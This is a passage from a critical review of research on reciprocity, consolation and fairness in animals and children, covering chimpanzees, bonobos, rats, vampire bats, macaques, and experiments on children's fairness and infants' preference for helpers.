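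The team published the full study in 2017. According to the Max Planck Society's *For a chimpanzee, one good turn deserves another*, the chimpanzees gave up extra food to reward their partner, and were especially generous when she had risked getting nothing. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* points out that this risk was only apparent, because the partner's choice was rigged.

This is better evidence of concern for a partner than most prosocial choice tests provide, because the same animals faced the same options with and without a favour from her. The chimpanzees might have been rewarding the partner to keep her helping. But she helped whatever they did, so a chimpanzee that learned only from the food it received should have drifted towards the selfish option when the generous one gave it less food. It may not have had enough trials to do so.

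In *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Reciprocal Prosociality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Schmelz, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2020) then asked whether chimpanzees reward anyone they see being helpful. A partner opened a box that sent a banana pellet either to the subject or to a third chimpanzee. The subject then took a prosocial choice test with the partner as the possible recipient. The subject found a pellet on its own side in every condition, so having just eaten could not explain any difference.

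| What the partner had done | Generous choices, first experiment | Generous choices, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fed the subject | 83% | 75% |
| Fed the third chimpanzee | 71% | 67% |
| Nothing | Not tested | 61% |

The chimpanzees were most generous after receiving a favour themselves, but the evidence is weak. It comes from six subjects and one partner. In the second experiment, the three conditions did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.12), although a favour to the subject differed from no favour when Schmelz and colleagues compared only those two conditions (p = 0.04).

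Schmelz and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of emotional bonding. But they also report that the favours had no lasting effect across breaks of ten to 28 days, which is hard to reconcile with emotional bookkeeping. With a learning rate of 0.1, the 16 favours in one condition would raise a liking from 0 to 0.81, and nothing in the rule would lower it during a break. They suggest that a bond started artificially needs upkeep, but a brief change of attitude explains the result more simply.

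Benozio and colleagues tested whether apes give food to a partner that has given them food. Apes that believed a partner had fed them on purpose returned the favour about as often as four-year-old children did. They were less consistent than the children in withholding food from a partner that had given them none.

Neither experiment gave the animals long to form a relationship. Benozio and colleagues warn that quick exchanges may not be enough to create the sympathy or resentment that reciprocity depends on. O'Hearn, Ruiz-Lambides and colleagues observe that researchers usually look for returned favours within minutes or hours, and much less often over months or years.

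### Rats and vampire bats

Some of the clearest evidence comes from rats, whose brains are much smaller than those of primates. In the experiments that Schweinfurth and Call review, one rat moves a platform to bring food to another, and up to six days later they swap roles. Rats give more food to partners that fed them than to partners that did not. They also give more to a partner that supplied banana than to one that supplied carrot, and they trade grooming for food.

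Rats seem to rely on attitudes when they return favours. They base their help on the last encounter, even though they can remember several partners, and they show no sign of forming bonds after living together for more than a year and a half. Female rats that have received help also become more helpful to rats they have never met, but less than they do to the rat that helped them.

The attitude depends on who provided the food. Rats did not repay a companion that had only been present when food arrived. If liking came only from pairing a companion with food, the rats should have come to like the bystander somewhat too. The prediction-error rule can explain this if something else predicted the food better than the bystander did, just as Kamin's rats learned nothing about a second signal when the first already predicted the outcome.

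Vampire bats seem to use something closer to emotional bookkeeping. A bat dies after two or three days without blood, but others can keep it alive by regurgitating part of their meal. Researchers removed bats from their colony, withheld food for a day and then returned them. The hungry bats got blood mostly from companions they had fed before, and past donations predicted who fed whom better than kinship did. Bonds between bats can last more than ten years. The amounts given and received do not match, so the bats are probably not keeping count.

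Reciprocity therefore doesn't require a primate brain. It might still require a social mechanism that mammals share, since researchers have linked the bats' donations to oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding.

### How common is reciprocity?

Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, argued that reciprocity should be rare in animals because it demands too much of them. Their first obstacle is delay. Animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, roughly according to this formula:

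present value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Rats discount food with a k of about 0.17 per second. A piece of food due in ten minutes is then worth about a hundredth of a piece now, so a rat that gave one piece away would need more than 100 back ten minutes later to make up for it. People discount money far more slowly, with a k of about 0.014 per month, so a sum due in 30 months keeps 70 per cent of its value.

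Limited counting ability also makes it hard to return favours. Rhesus monkeys reliably choose the larger of two amounts when both are below four, but with larger amounts they need a big difference. An animal that can't tell eight pieces from ten is easy to cheat. It must also remember who gave what, and new encounters interfere with its memories of old ones.

Stevens and Hauser found the experimental record unimpressive too. Cotton-top tamarins pulled a tool to feed a partner more often if the partner always did the same for them. But they pulled in fewer than half the trials, and they gave less as the game went on. Blue jays cooperated consistently only when the partner copied their moves and the food piled up in view before they could eat it, which made an immediate reward less tempting.

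Schweinfurth and Call reply that these obstacles apply mainly to calculated reciprocity. A rat that feeds a partner because the partner fed it last week is responding to the past, so it has no future reward to discount. It also does not need to count, or to remember more than one fact about each partner.

They also argue that if reciprocity required an accurate memory of past favours, people should not have it either. People tracking ten partners in a laboratory game made errors more than 20 per cent of the time, while mathematical models suggest that reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in groups of four if error rates reach even 2 per cent. Early human groups had more than 30 members.

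This reply is convincing about how animals return favours but less so about how exchanges begin. The first gift cannot be a response to an earlier one, and rats discount delayed rewards so steeply that its eventual return is almost worthless to them. Something else has to prompt the first gift, such as family ties, tolerance of a companion that takes food, or the pleasure of company.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as reciprocity. Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, complains that sceptics "define reciprocity out of existence" by demanding sophisticated thought and quick repayment from a single partner. Stevens himself later took a broader view, arguing with Duque in *The psychology of reciprocal altruism* (2016) that different forms of reciprocity require different psychological building blocks.

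The evidence has weakened the case for scepticism about reciprocity. *Revisiting the possibility of reciprocal help in non-human primates* (2019), a systematic review, found more positive than negative results in both observations and experiments. We can learn little about the size of the effects from a count of results, and positive results are easier to publish. Still, reciprocity in the broad sense looks common. There is no good evidence that even capuchins keep count of favours, although the monkeys in the experiments designed to detect this had not shown that they understood the task.

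### Expectations between friends

A liking built up from past favours also carries an expectation of future ones. When a friend gives less than usual, the prediction error is negative, but the same offer from a stranger would not disappoint. Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025), in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, propose that expectations tied to particular relationships came first and evolved into expectations of fairness in human ancestors. General learning could produce the first stage, but expecting fair treatment from a stranger requires a further step.

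Ritov and colleagues reported in 2025 that chimpanzees steal less from their friends and expect their friends to steal less from them. A chimpanzee could have learned to expect this of a particular companion after years of not being robbed by it. It could also be applying a general expectation to anyone it likes.

Relationships are only one influence on whether animals return a favour, and Brosnan's 2024 review, *How context influences animals' decisions about reciprocity*, examines such influences. To separate the two explanations of the theft result, researchers could let a newcomer groom a chimpanzee regularly but never give the pair any food to steal. If the chimpanzee then left its food unguarded beside the newcomer, its trust would extend beyond what it had learned about that companion and food.

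## Observations of apes comforting each other

In 1979 de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen reported that after fights among the chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo, victims were more likely than chance to have friendly contact with a companion that had not taken part. They called this consolation. They assumed that the contact calmed the victim but did not test it, and they did not separate hugs that a bystander offered from hugs that the victim sought. Later researchers have mostly worked on those two gaps. Their evidence has one advantage over the giving experiments because chimpanzees do not have to be taught what a hug does.

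### How researchers measure it

Friends touch each other often anyway, so a hug after a fight may be a coincidence. De Waal and another colleague worked out a remedy in 1983, while studying rhesus macaques. An observer follows the victim for five or ten minutes after the fight. A day or so later, at about the same hour and with no fight beforehand, the observer follows the same animal for the same length of time. If friendly contact comes sooner after the fight than in the calm period, the pair of observations counts as "attracted", and if it comes sooner in the calm period, the pair counts as "dispersed". Researchers often reduce the result to one number:

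contact tendency = (attracted pairs − dispersed pairs) / all pairs

Suppose an observer collects 100 pairs, of which 30 are attracted, 10 are dispersed and 60 show no difference. The tendency is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2. Counting only what happened after fights would give 0.3 or more.

Observers leave out contact that the victim asked for, since the friend may just have been responding to the request.

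Observers judge whether the victim calms down by counting how often it scratches and grooms itself. Primates do this more when given drugs that raise anxiety and less when given drugs that lower it. The measure is still indirect, and an ape may scratch less during an embrace simply because it is using its arms.

### Does the contact calm the victim?

Romero and de Waal (2010) found only two studies that had formally tested whether comfort from a bystander reduces a chimpanzee's stress after a fight, and the two disagreed. In the first to find an effect, Orlaith Fraser, Daniel Stahl and Filippo Aureli watched about 30 chimpanzees at Chester Zoo for 21 months. Victims that had not made up with their opponents scratched and groomed themselves about three times as often as normal, according to National Geographic's *Chimps console each other to reduce stress after fights*. Contact from a bystander,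 usually a companion that had a valuable relationship with the victim, reduced this scratching and self-grooming.

Koski and Sterck (2007), in *Triadic postconflict affiliation in captive chimpanzees*, had found no such effect in 643 matched pairs, whoever the consoler was. Bystanders in their group also approached aggressors as often as victims, which is odd if they were responding to distress, because victims are usually more upset than aggressors. It may also matter that victims at Chester almost never took out their frustration on bystanders, while victims in Koski and Sterck's group did so more often, giving bystanders there more reason to be wary.

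The results from bonobos are more favourable but should be read with caution. In *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, Clay and de Waal (2013) studied 36 bonobos at a sanctuary. The victims' average scratching rate was 0.37 in calm periods, 0.43 after fights with no friendly contact and 0.19 after fights with consolation. The first two rates do not differ significantly, so the fights had not measurably raised scratching. Consoled victims scratched much less than in calm periods, which looks more like a general effect of touch than recovery from distress. The direct comparison between victims with and without consolation gave p = 0.048, above the threshold of 0.016 that Clay and de Waal had set to allow for multiple tests.

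In *Bonobos Protect and Console Friends and Kin*, Palagi and Norscia (2013) compared contact started by bystanders with contact started by victims. Victims were less likely to be attacked again after either kind, but their anxious behaviour returned to normal only when the bystander started the contact. Neither touch alone nor the lower risk of another attack can explain this difference, since both kinds of contact involved both. The difference may depend on who gave the contact, since unrequested contact came mostly from relatives and then from friends.

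A weakness of all these studies is that the bystanders chose whom to approach. If they avoided the most agitated victims, the victims they hugged were already calmer before the hug.

### Some chimpanzees console more than others

*Long-term consistency in chimpanzee consolation behaviour reflects empathetic personalities* (Webb, Romero and colleagues, 2017) used records of 3,003 fights among 44 chimpanzees in two groups at the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia. A technician had watched the groups for 90 minutes about once a week, one of them for eight years, so the researchers could follow the same animals as they grew up.

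Webb and colleagues found that chimpanzees differed consistently in how readily they consoled others, even after accounting for rank, age, sex, kinship, friendship and the number of fights each had witnessed. How much a chimpanzee touched others in calm periods did not predict how much it consoled, so the consolers were not just the most affectionate animals. Among 22 chimpanzees observed at more than one stage of life, the tendency to console when younger had a correlation of 0.61 with the tendency when older. With so few animals, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.82.

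A stable tendency to console need not be inherited. Webb and colleagues list genes, hormones, mothers and social surroundings as possible causes, and a chimpanzee that learned early on that hugs go well might keep hugging for life. Chimpanzees that consoled more also tended to be better integrated in their groups (a correlation of 0.43), but this could be because consoling wins friends or because popular animals risk less by approaching a victim.

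Consolation also declined with age. Infant chimpanzees (aged one to four) and juveniles consoled more than adolescents and adults did. This counts against the idea that consolation requires sophisticated reasoning about other minds, which should improve as a chimpanzee matures. It is weaker evidence that the response is inborn, because a three-year-old could have learned it from being hugged.

### Bonobos and chimpanzees in two sanctuaries

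Bonobos have a reputation for being gentler than chimpanzees, and they have about twice the density of serotonin-carrying nerve fibres in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. In *Within-species variation eclipses between-species differences in Pan consolation*, Brooker, Webb and colleagues (2025) therefore expected bonobos to console others more than chimpanzees do.

Observers watched 40 bonobos for 600 hours and 50 chimpanzees for 800 hours. The bonobos lived in two groups at Lola ya Bonobo, a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the chimpanzees lived in one group at Chimfunshi, a sanctuary in Zambia. Both sanctuaries hold rescued orphans as well as apes born there, and rearing may affect how an ape responds to distress. Whenever an ape screamed, whimpered, threw a tantrum or fled, with or without a fight beforehand, an observer filmed it for five minutes and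 noted which apes were nearby. If the distressed ape first approached a bystander and asked for contact, nothing that bystander did afterwards counted as consolation.

At least one bystander consoled the victim in 127 of 276 events (46 per cent), at rates of 47 per cent for bonobos and 45 per cent for chimpanzees. Brooker and colleagues did not observe matched calm periods for comparison, because earlier work had shown consolation in both species. They estimated from that work that 11 of the 55 bonobo cases and 9 of the 72 chimpanzee cases might be contact that would have happened anyway. Excluding those cases lowers the rates to 38 per cent for bonobos and 39 per cent for chimpanzees.

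The two species therefore look very similar, but the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The model's 89 per cent interval for the effect of species runs from −0.94 to 1.11, so one species' odds of consoling could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3 times the other's. The model also did not account for the kind of event, although distress without a fight made up 45 per cent of the bonobo events and only 6 per cent of the chimpanzee events. If apes respond differently to a tantrum and a beating, this imbalance could hide a real difference between the species.

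Within each species, Brooker and colleagues looked at every bystander present at every event.

| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives on the mother's side | Odds of consoling about 10 times as high | No clear effect |
| Closer companions | Not tested | Odds 1.3 times as high for each standard deviation of closeness |
| Younger victims | Received more consolation | No clear effect |
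| Younger bystanders | Consoled more | Consoled more, with a steeper decline in males |
| High-ranking bystanders | Consoled more than low-ranking ones | No clear effect |

Young male chimpanzees consoled the most. Males consoled less as adults, perhaps because they seldom saw a friend in trouble and were otherwise just as willing. An adult male's closest companions are other adult males, who were the victims in only 17 of the 160 chimpanzee events, compared with 103 for adult females.

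Results on whether one sex consoles more than the other are less consistent elsewhere. An earlier analysis of the Yerkes chimpanzees found that females consoled more than males, according to Webb's summary of that work, but the 2017 analysis of the same groups found no difference after accounting for individual tendencies and other factors.

The difference between the sanctuary chimpanzees and bonobos in the effect of kinship may be partly an artefact of the models. The chimpanzee model included both kinship and closeness, while the bonobo model included only kinship, so its kinship estimate would also include the effect of relatives spending time together. Despite its title, the study did not directly compare variation within species with variation between them. It found clear effects of age and relationships within species and no clear effect of species. It also provides little evidence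 about differences between groups, because it included only one group of chimpanzees and the two bonobo groups did not clearly differ.

### Differences between communities

Wild chimpanzees provide better evidence of variation between groups. In the Budongo Forest in Uganda, bystanders consoled victims after 3.3 per cent of fights, no more than expected from their behaviour in calm periods. In the Mahale Mountains in Tanzania, bystanders did so after about 22 per cent. Both communities belong to the eastern subspecies, so a large inherited difference is unlikely. The Budongo chimpanzees have a steeper and harsher dominance hierarchy, which could make it riskier to approach a victim.

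The size of the gap may partly reflect how the observers counted. *Receiving Post-Conflict Affiliation from the Enemy's Friend Reconciles Former Opponents* (Wittig and Boesch, 2010) reports that in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, a bystander made friendly contact with one of the opponents after 164 of 876 fights, or 19 per cent. In only 26 cases, or 3 per cent, was the bystander an adult that approached the victim. The observers followed only one opponent at a time and so probably missed about half of these cases, but correcting for that would raise the figure only to about 6 per cent.

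If the gap between Budongo and Mahale is real, social conditions affect how often chimpanzees console others. Young chimpanzees at Budongo might learn not to console if they get slapped when they approach a victim. But fear of being slapped could equally suppress an inborn urge to comfort.

Chimpanzees and bonobos also hug before trouble starts. Scimex's *Hugs may be an ancient tool for social harmony, ape study shows* describes a 2026 study in which Brooker, Zanna Clay and their colleagues observed 116 apes in five groups at the same two sanctuaries. In 60 sessions, the researchers filmed the apes for five minutes before releasing food into a small area. Apes that gave and received more reassuring touch, such as pats and embraces, then spent more time feeding beside others. The link was strongest between female bonobos and between male chimpanzees, and clearest in the more tolerant groups.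 Some male chimpanzees put their fingers into each other's mouths, despite the considerable risk of being bitten.

Here the ape doing the touching stands to gain a peaceful meal, so ordinary reward learning could easily maintain the habit even when no ape is in distress. But the researchers had not yet tested whether the pairs that touched were the ones that later ate together. Relaxed, sociable apes may simply touch others more and eat together more.

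### Other reasons to approach a victim

A bystander that hugs a victim may not be trying to comfort it. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, which make different predictions about whom the bystander will approach and what will happen next.

| Reason for the contact | Whom the bystander should approach | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting the victim | Its own relatives and friends | The victim calms down |
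| Avoiding an attack | Victims likely to turn on it | The victim attacks it less |
| Mending a relationship | Opponents of its friends | The opponents make up |
| Calming itself | Any reassuring companion | The bystander calms down |
| Habit learned from reward | Whoever usually returns the contact | The bystander gets a hug or grooming |

Victims of aggression sometimes attack a bystander, and bystanders could use a friendly touch to avoid this. The clearest evidence comes from mandrills, large African monkeys. Schino and Marini (2012), in *Self-Protective Function of Post-Conflict Bystander Affiliation in Mandrills*, collected 576 matched pairs of observations on 12 victims at Rome's zoo. Contact came mostly from the bystanders that victims often attacked, not from relatives or grooming partners, and it did not reduce the victim's scratching. No victim attacked a bystander after that bystander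 had touched it. On average, the touch came 50 seconds after the fight and attacks on bystanders came at 121 seconds, which is consistent with touch preventing attacks.

Touching the victim also seems to protect bystanders in some chimpanzees. In a follow-up on the group in which contact had not reduced stress, Koski and Sterck found that victims were less likely to attack a bystander that had touched them. The victims attacked just as often overall but picked different targets. In most of the other ape studies, though, the consolers are mainly the victim's relatives and friends, which have the least to fear from it, so self-protection explains those cases poorly.

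Wittig and Boesch tested three of the explanations on the same data from Taï. They scored each pair of chimpanzees from 1 to 3, based on whether they shared food and supported each other in fights. Females, which made 22 of the 26 contacts with victims, tended to approach victims that their own friends had attacked, as if making peace on the friend's behalf. When a bystander approached the aggressor, the opponents were more likely to be friendly afterwards if the bystander was a friend of the victim. Wittig and Boesch conclude that the evidence is strong for mending relationships, moderate for consolation and absent for self-protection.

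"Strong" seems too generous for the contacts with victims. None of the relationships predicted what the victim did next, which is unsurprising with 26 cases. Wittig and Boesch also report that opponents became as tolerant of each other as usual if the aggressor's good friend had approached the victim. They infer this because they found no significant delay before the next friendly contact, but the confidence interval runs from about a third of the normal delay to almost five times it. Their test of consolation was also not very sensitive, since they looked at whether the victim's next encounter was friendly and not at whether the victim scratched less.

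There is better evidence in baboons that a bystander can make peace on another's behalf. Wittig and colleagues played victims a recording of friendly grunts from a relative of the aggressor, and the victims then tolerated the aggressor more. Chimpanzee bystanders also approach aggressors, perhaps for several reasons. Romero, Castellanos and de Waal (2011) found in *Post-Conflict Affiliation by Chimpanzees with Aggressors* that this contact was associated with less further aggression and happened mostly between close companions.

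Watching a fight is stressful, and a bystander might hug the victim to calm itself. *Monkey see, monkey feel*, a 2021 study of marmosets, raises this possibility for consolation in general. The idea fits well with emotional contagion. But a bystander that wanted only reassurance should do better with a calm friend than with a screaming victim. The ape studies described here measured stress in victims but not in bystanders, so they cannot show whether bystanders hug to calm themselves. An obvious next step would be to record the bystander's scratching before and after the hug.

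Primates might also console others because they have learned that it is rewarding. Barbary macaques approach the losers of fights to get a chance to groom them, according to *Why help others*, a 2023 review. Young primates enjoy being held from the start, and victims may be unusually willing to hold them. A young chimpanzee could learn that a screaming companion is likely to hug it, much as it learns that red fruit is ripe, and would need only a built-in reward for touch.

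Learning is hard to rule out as an explanation. Comparisons with matched calm periods show that apes touch victims more than usual, but a learned response to a cue would produce the same increase. Apes also console less as they get older, although a rewarded habit should grow stronger with practice. The rewards may shrink with age, however, since adults tolerate infants that climb all over them but may bite an adolescent that tries the same. *The expression of empathy in human's closest relatives, bonobos and chimpanzees* (Brooker, Webb and colleagues, 2024) suggests that apes become choosier about companions as they age. It also suggests that if consolation is partly learned, groups could develop their own customs.

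Existing records could test the habit explanation. If reward maintains consolation, a bystander should be less likely to approach a victim again after the victim responds to its hug with a shove, and more likely after the victim grooms it for a long time. If a bystander kept returning to victims that gave it nothing, the pleasure of touch would be a much less likely explanation.

### Monkeys and other animals

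In the 1990s de Waal and Aureli compared chimpanzees with four species of macaque and found consolation only in the chimpanzees. One explanation was that monkeys can't work out that another animal needs comfort. Japanese macaque mothers, for example, show no sign of distress when another monkey attacks their young, and do not touch them more afterwards. The other explanation was that approaching a victim is too dangerous in a strict macaque hierarchy.

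Later findings favour the second explanation, at least in part. Tonkean macaques, which have an unusually relaxed social life, do console. Brooker and colleagues report in their review that these macaques mainly console close grooming partners, and that the victims scratch less afterwards. Japanese macaques, which are much less tolerant, do not console. Such close relatives are unlikely to differ greatly in intelligence. They may have inherited different temperaments, or each young macaque may learn how dangerous its neighbours are.

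The evidence from other monkeys is thin. Stump-tailed macaques touch victims more after a fight, but they use brief sexual gestures instead of grooming, and the macaques that do this are not the victim's relatives. They are at least as likely to be protecting themselves as comforting the victim. Researchers have looked for consolation in several baboon and lemur species and have not found it.

Some more distant species resemble apes more in this respect. Clay and de Waal (2014) list gorillas, ravens, dogs, wolves and African elephants, and researchers have since reported consolation in voles. Rooks console only their mates. These reports vary in quality, and few tested whether the victim became calmer. According to *Wild jackdaws respond to their partner's distress, but not with consolation* (2021), most study designs leave room for other explanations. Jackdaws also mate for the long term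 but don't console their partners, so having a valuable partner and responding to its distress are evidently not enough to produce comforting.

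## What rearing, group membership and teaching change

If apes learn to comfort each other, those that missed the relevant experience should not do it, and unusual experience should lead to unusual ways of comforting. Researchers can test this using orphanages, foster litters and laboratory games.

If an animal raised without some experience lacks a response, that is only weak evidence that the response is learned. A kitten that spends its early weeks with one eye covered stays nearly blind in that eye, yet cats don't learn to see in the way they learn where to find food. Experience can also supply the target of a response without creating the response. A gosling's urge to follow is not learned, but it learns whom to follow from the first moving thing it meets after hatching, even if that is a person.

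### Orphaned bonobos

Most of the bonobos at Lola ya Bonobo lost their mothers to the bushmeat and pet trades, and typically arrived between one and three years old. Each had a human substitute mother and a nursery group before joining a larger group. A few bonobos were born at the sanctuary and grew up with their own mothers. In *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, Clay and de Waal found that these mother-reared bonobos consoled victims more often than the orphans did, and made up more often with their own opponents.

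The comparison rests on only six mother-reared bonobos, all juveniles. Besides losing the chance to learn from a mother, most of the orphans had suffered trauma, illness and hunger before their rescue. The mother-reared bonobos still had their mothers in the group, and a young bonobo with a powerful ally can approach a screaming victim more safely. Only an eighth of their consoling contacts were with their mothers, so they were not just running to them.

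Kordon, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos*, extended the comparison to 2021. Their analysis of consolation covered 1,071 episodes of distress and 61 bonobos aged up to 14, 16 of them mother-reared. They excluded contact between mothers and offspring and between maternal siblings, because orphans had fewer such relatives. Among the mother-reared bonobos, the odds of consoling fell by almost half with each standard deviation increase in age. The orphans' odds stayed level with age, at about those of the older mother-reared bonobos.

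The gap is therefore mostly between young bonobos, which makes a permanent loss of empathy unlikely. It may also overstate the effect of rearing, because the sanctuary releases fully rehabilitated bonobos into the wild, which may have removed some of the best-adjusted orphans from the sample.

Neither study removed the experience animals would need to learn consolation. The orphans had spent their first months or years with their mothers, and human carers then looked after them, so they had presumably been held many times when upset. The fact that they console others is therefore no evidence that consolation is inborn.

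The timing of deprivation could be more revealing. Kordon and colleagues cite studies of children adopted from orphanages, whose social and emotional difficulties were more likely to last if the deprivation had continued beyond their first six months. This looks a little like the kitten's early sensitive period. But many of the children also had lasting cognitive difficulties, so the damage went beyond social responses.

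### Rats raised by another strain

Fostering changes an animal's companions without isolating it. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, used it to test whether rats are born with a tendency to help their own strain. On each of 12 days, a male white rat spent an hour in an arena with another rat trapped in a tube whose door opened only from the outside. The trapped rat was either white or from a black-and-white strain.

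| Whom the free rat had lived with | Trapped rat | Free rats that learned to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| White rats | White cage mate | 6 of 8 |
| White rats | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| White rats | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
| A black-and-white rat for two weeks | That cage mate | 5 of 7 |
| A black-and-white rat for two weeks | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Black-and-white rats from birth | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
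| Black-and-white rats from birth | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

The last two rows suggest that the preference for the rat's own strain in the first three is not inborn. White rats that grew up in black-and-white litters mostly freed black-and-white strangers and ignored white ones. The single exception was the only fostered rat that had been with other white pups after its eyes opened.

The fostering result is weaker on its own than it looks. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between 5 of 8 and 1 of 8, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 0.12. The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger, since about 70 per cent of rats freed a rat of a familiar strain and 21 per cent freed one of an unfamiliar strain.

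The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others, and those that opened the door took longer to start. No group of white rats grew up with white foster mothers, so the experiment can't show whether fostering itself caused the anxiety. Anxiety might have made the fostered rats less helpful overall, but it doesn't easily explain why they helped one strain and not the other.

Experience therefore seems to determine which rats a rat will free. But an inherited rule such as "help the kind of animal you live with" would produce the same results, so experience may not be the source of the motive. The free rat may also have wanted company of a kind it knew, rather than acting out of concern.

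*In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, describes work by Breton and colleagues in which adolescent rats treated familiar and unfamiliar strains alike, while adults favoured the familiar one. If this finding holds, living with a strain may not create the willingness to help it. Young rats might start out helping any rat and become choosier as they mature.

Researchers could distinguish an inherited rule from learned value by making the shared housing unpleasant. If a white rat got a mild puff of air whenever its black-and-white cage mate came near, it would become familiar with that strain but associate it with something bad. If helping depends on reward learning, the white rat should then leave black-and-white rats trapped, but if it follows an inherited rule based on familiarity alone, the white rat should still free them.

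### Chimpanzee groups with different habits

Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, compared groups of chimpanzees in neighbouring enclosures at the Chimfunshi sanctuary. The groups had the same climate and keepers but did not mix. The researchers installed a button that, while held down, released fruit juice from a fountain about five metres away. The chimpanzee holding the button couldn't drink at the same time, so the juice went to whoever was at the fountain.

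Three groups took part, and the analysis covered the 29 chimpanzees that pushed at least three times. Their pushes became more frequent and longer over about 27 two-hour sessions. They pushed much less in control sessions, when the juice flowed out of reach outside the enclosure.

The control rules out simple enjoyment of the button, but not self-interest, because the fountain was out of reach and the chimpanzee had no reason to hope for a drink. After 1,174 of the 3,636 pushes, the chimpanzee that pushed went or started towards the fountain itself. Pushing still increased over time when van Leeuwen and colleagues excluded those pushes, but an occasional drink could have kept the habit going. They acknowledge that the experiment can't identify the motive.

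One of the three groups gave juice more often per minute than the other two. In the least tolerant group, whose members were least willing to gather around scattered peanuts, a smaller share of pushes benefited anyone, and more of the benefits went to relatives. Van Leeuwen and colleagues connect generosity with tolerance, but they compared only three groups, and one of the two more tolerant groups gave juice no more often than the least tolerant one. The number of chimpanzees that benefit also depends on how many dare to stand at the fountain together, so it partly measures tolerance.

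Groups can differ because of who is in them, and not only because the young learn a tradition from the old. DeTroy, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *Cofeeding tolerance in chimpanzees depends on group composition*, repeated the peanut test in the Chimfunshi groups over eight years. Tolerance fell when a group had more infants under three, whose mothers tended to keep away from males, and rose when it had more juvenile and adolescent females. When they adjusted for such differences in membership, the gaps between groups shrank but did not disappear. Tradition, the temperaments of particular chimpanzees, or both could explain the remaining gaps.

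Wild baboons provide better evidence of tradition. DeTroy and colleagues describe a troop, studied by Robert Sapolsky and Lisa Share, in which many of the most aggressive males died at about the same time. The troop became unusually peaceful and stayed that way for generations. Male baboons leave their birth troop as they mature, so the later males had grown up elsewhere and must have adjusted to their new companions. They became more relaxed and friendly, but they could have done so without gaining any new concern for others.

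### Which divisions children reject

Human societies differ far more than neighbouring chimpanzee groups, and studying children can show when people begin to follow local habits. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children, with deciders aged four to 15, in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter set out food treats for each pair, and the decider chose whether both children got their share or neither did. Some deciders received offers of one treat for themselves and four for their partner, while others received the reverse. All deciders also received equal offers of one treat each.

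Children in all seven societies came to reject getting less. American and Canadian children did so by the age of four to six, while children in a Maya village in Mexico did so only by about ten. Children came to reject getting more in only three societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, and they did so several years after they began to reject getting less.

Unlike the capuchin that threw away its cucumber, these children could take away their partner's advantage. Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows how different the two kinds of rejection are:

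accept one against four: 1 − α × (4 − 1) = 1 − 3α

accept four against one: 4 − β × (4 − 1) = 4 − 3β

reject either: 0

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a child should reject one treat when its partner gets four if α, its envy, is above 1/3. It should reject four treats when its partner gets one only if β, its dislike of being ahead, is above 4/3, but Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is always below 1. So an ordinary dislike of being ahead can't explain why a child would give up four treats, especially since the partner loses one too. The child is more likely to be following a rule about equal shares or trying to look fair.

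Blake and colleagues consider two explanations for the difference between societies. Ugandan children may have learned to reject an advantage from Western adults, who promote equal division, because their schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. The Ugandan children may also have had other reasons. Children in the other four societies may come to reject an advantage at an older age than the study covered.

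The more widespread response, rejecting the smaller share, is the more likely of the two to be built in. But children everywhere compete with each other, so they could all learn that it helps to stop a rival from getting ahead. The response appeared late in the Maya village, which fits this idea because most pairs there already knew each other and may have been less competitive. A child who sees four treats go to someone else may also just be disappointed, as a monkey may be when it sees grapes, though disappointment can't explain why a child would reject the larger share.

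Whether a child accepts an offer also depends on how the child feels about the partner. Wang (2025), in *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, had 111 Chinese children aged 10 to 12 play the ultimatum game. Those who first read about their partner's life in extreme poverty accepted more offers that gave them less than their partner and rejected more offers that gave them more. They also gave the partner more coins when they divided the money themselves.

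Wang interprets all three results as altruism. The first and third fit that description, but the second fits less well, because rejecting a generous offer left the poor partner with nothing. Those who rejected it may not have wanted to profit from someone in need. If so, concern for a person can change which division seems acceptable without improving that person's outcome.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

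If infants already prefer kind individuals in their first year, teaching has had less time to produce that preference. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues showed six- and ten-month-olds a character struggling up a hill, with one character helping it and another getting in its way. Most of the infants then reached for the helper. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) gives the simpler explanation that the infants may have been responding to conspicuous events in the scenes instead of judging the characters' behaviour.

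A much larger study, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), did not replicate the finding. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months, in the analysis. Of these, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. With this many infants, chance should move the figure by no more than about four percentage points either way, so a strong preference in this task is very unlikely.

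Slightly older infants did no better in Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, where 16 of 32 reached for the helper even though Hamlin had advised on the procedure. But in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), infants looked more at a helper in a different scene, which involved a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, or the ball scene may be easier to follow. Infants may also look more at a character because it interests them, without liking it.

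These results remove much of the hill experiment's support for an inborn moral sense. But they are only weak evidence that children learn to prefer helpers, because inherited traits can appear late, as adult teeth do.

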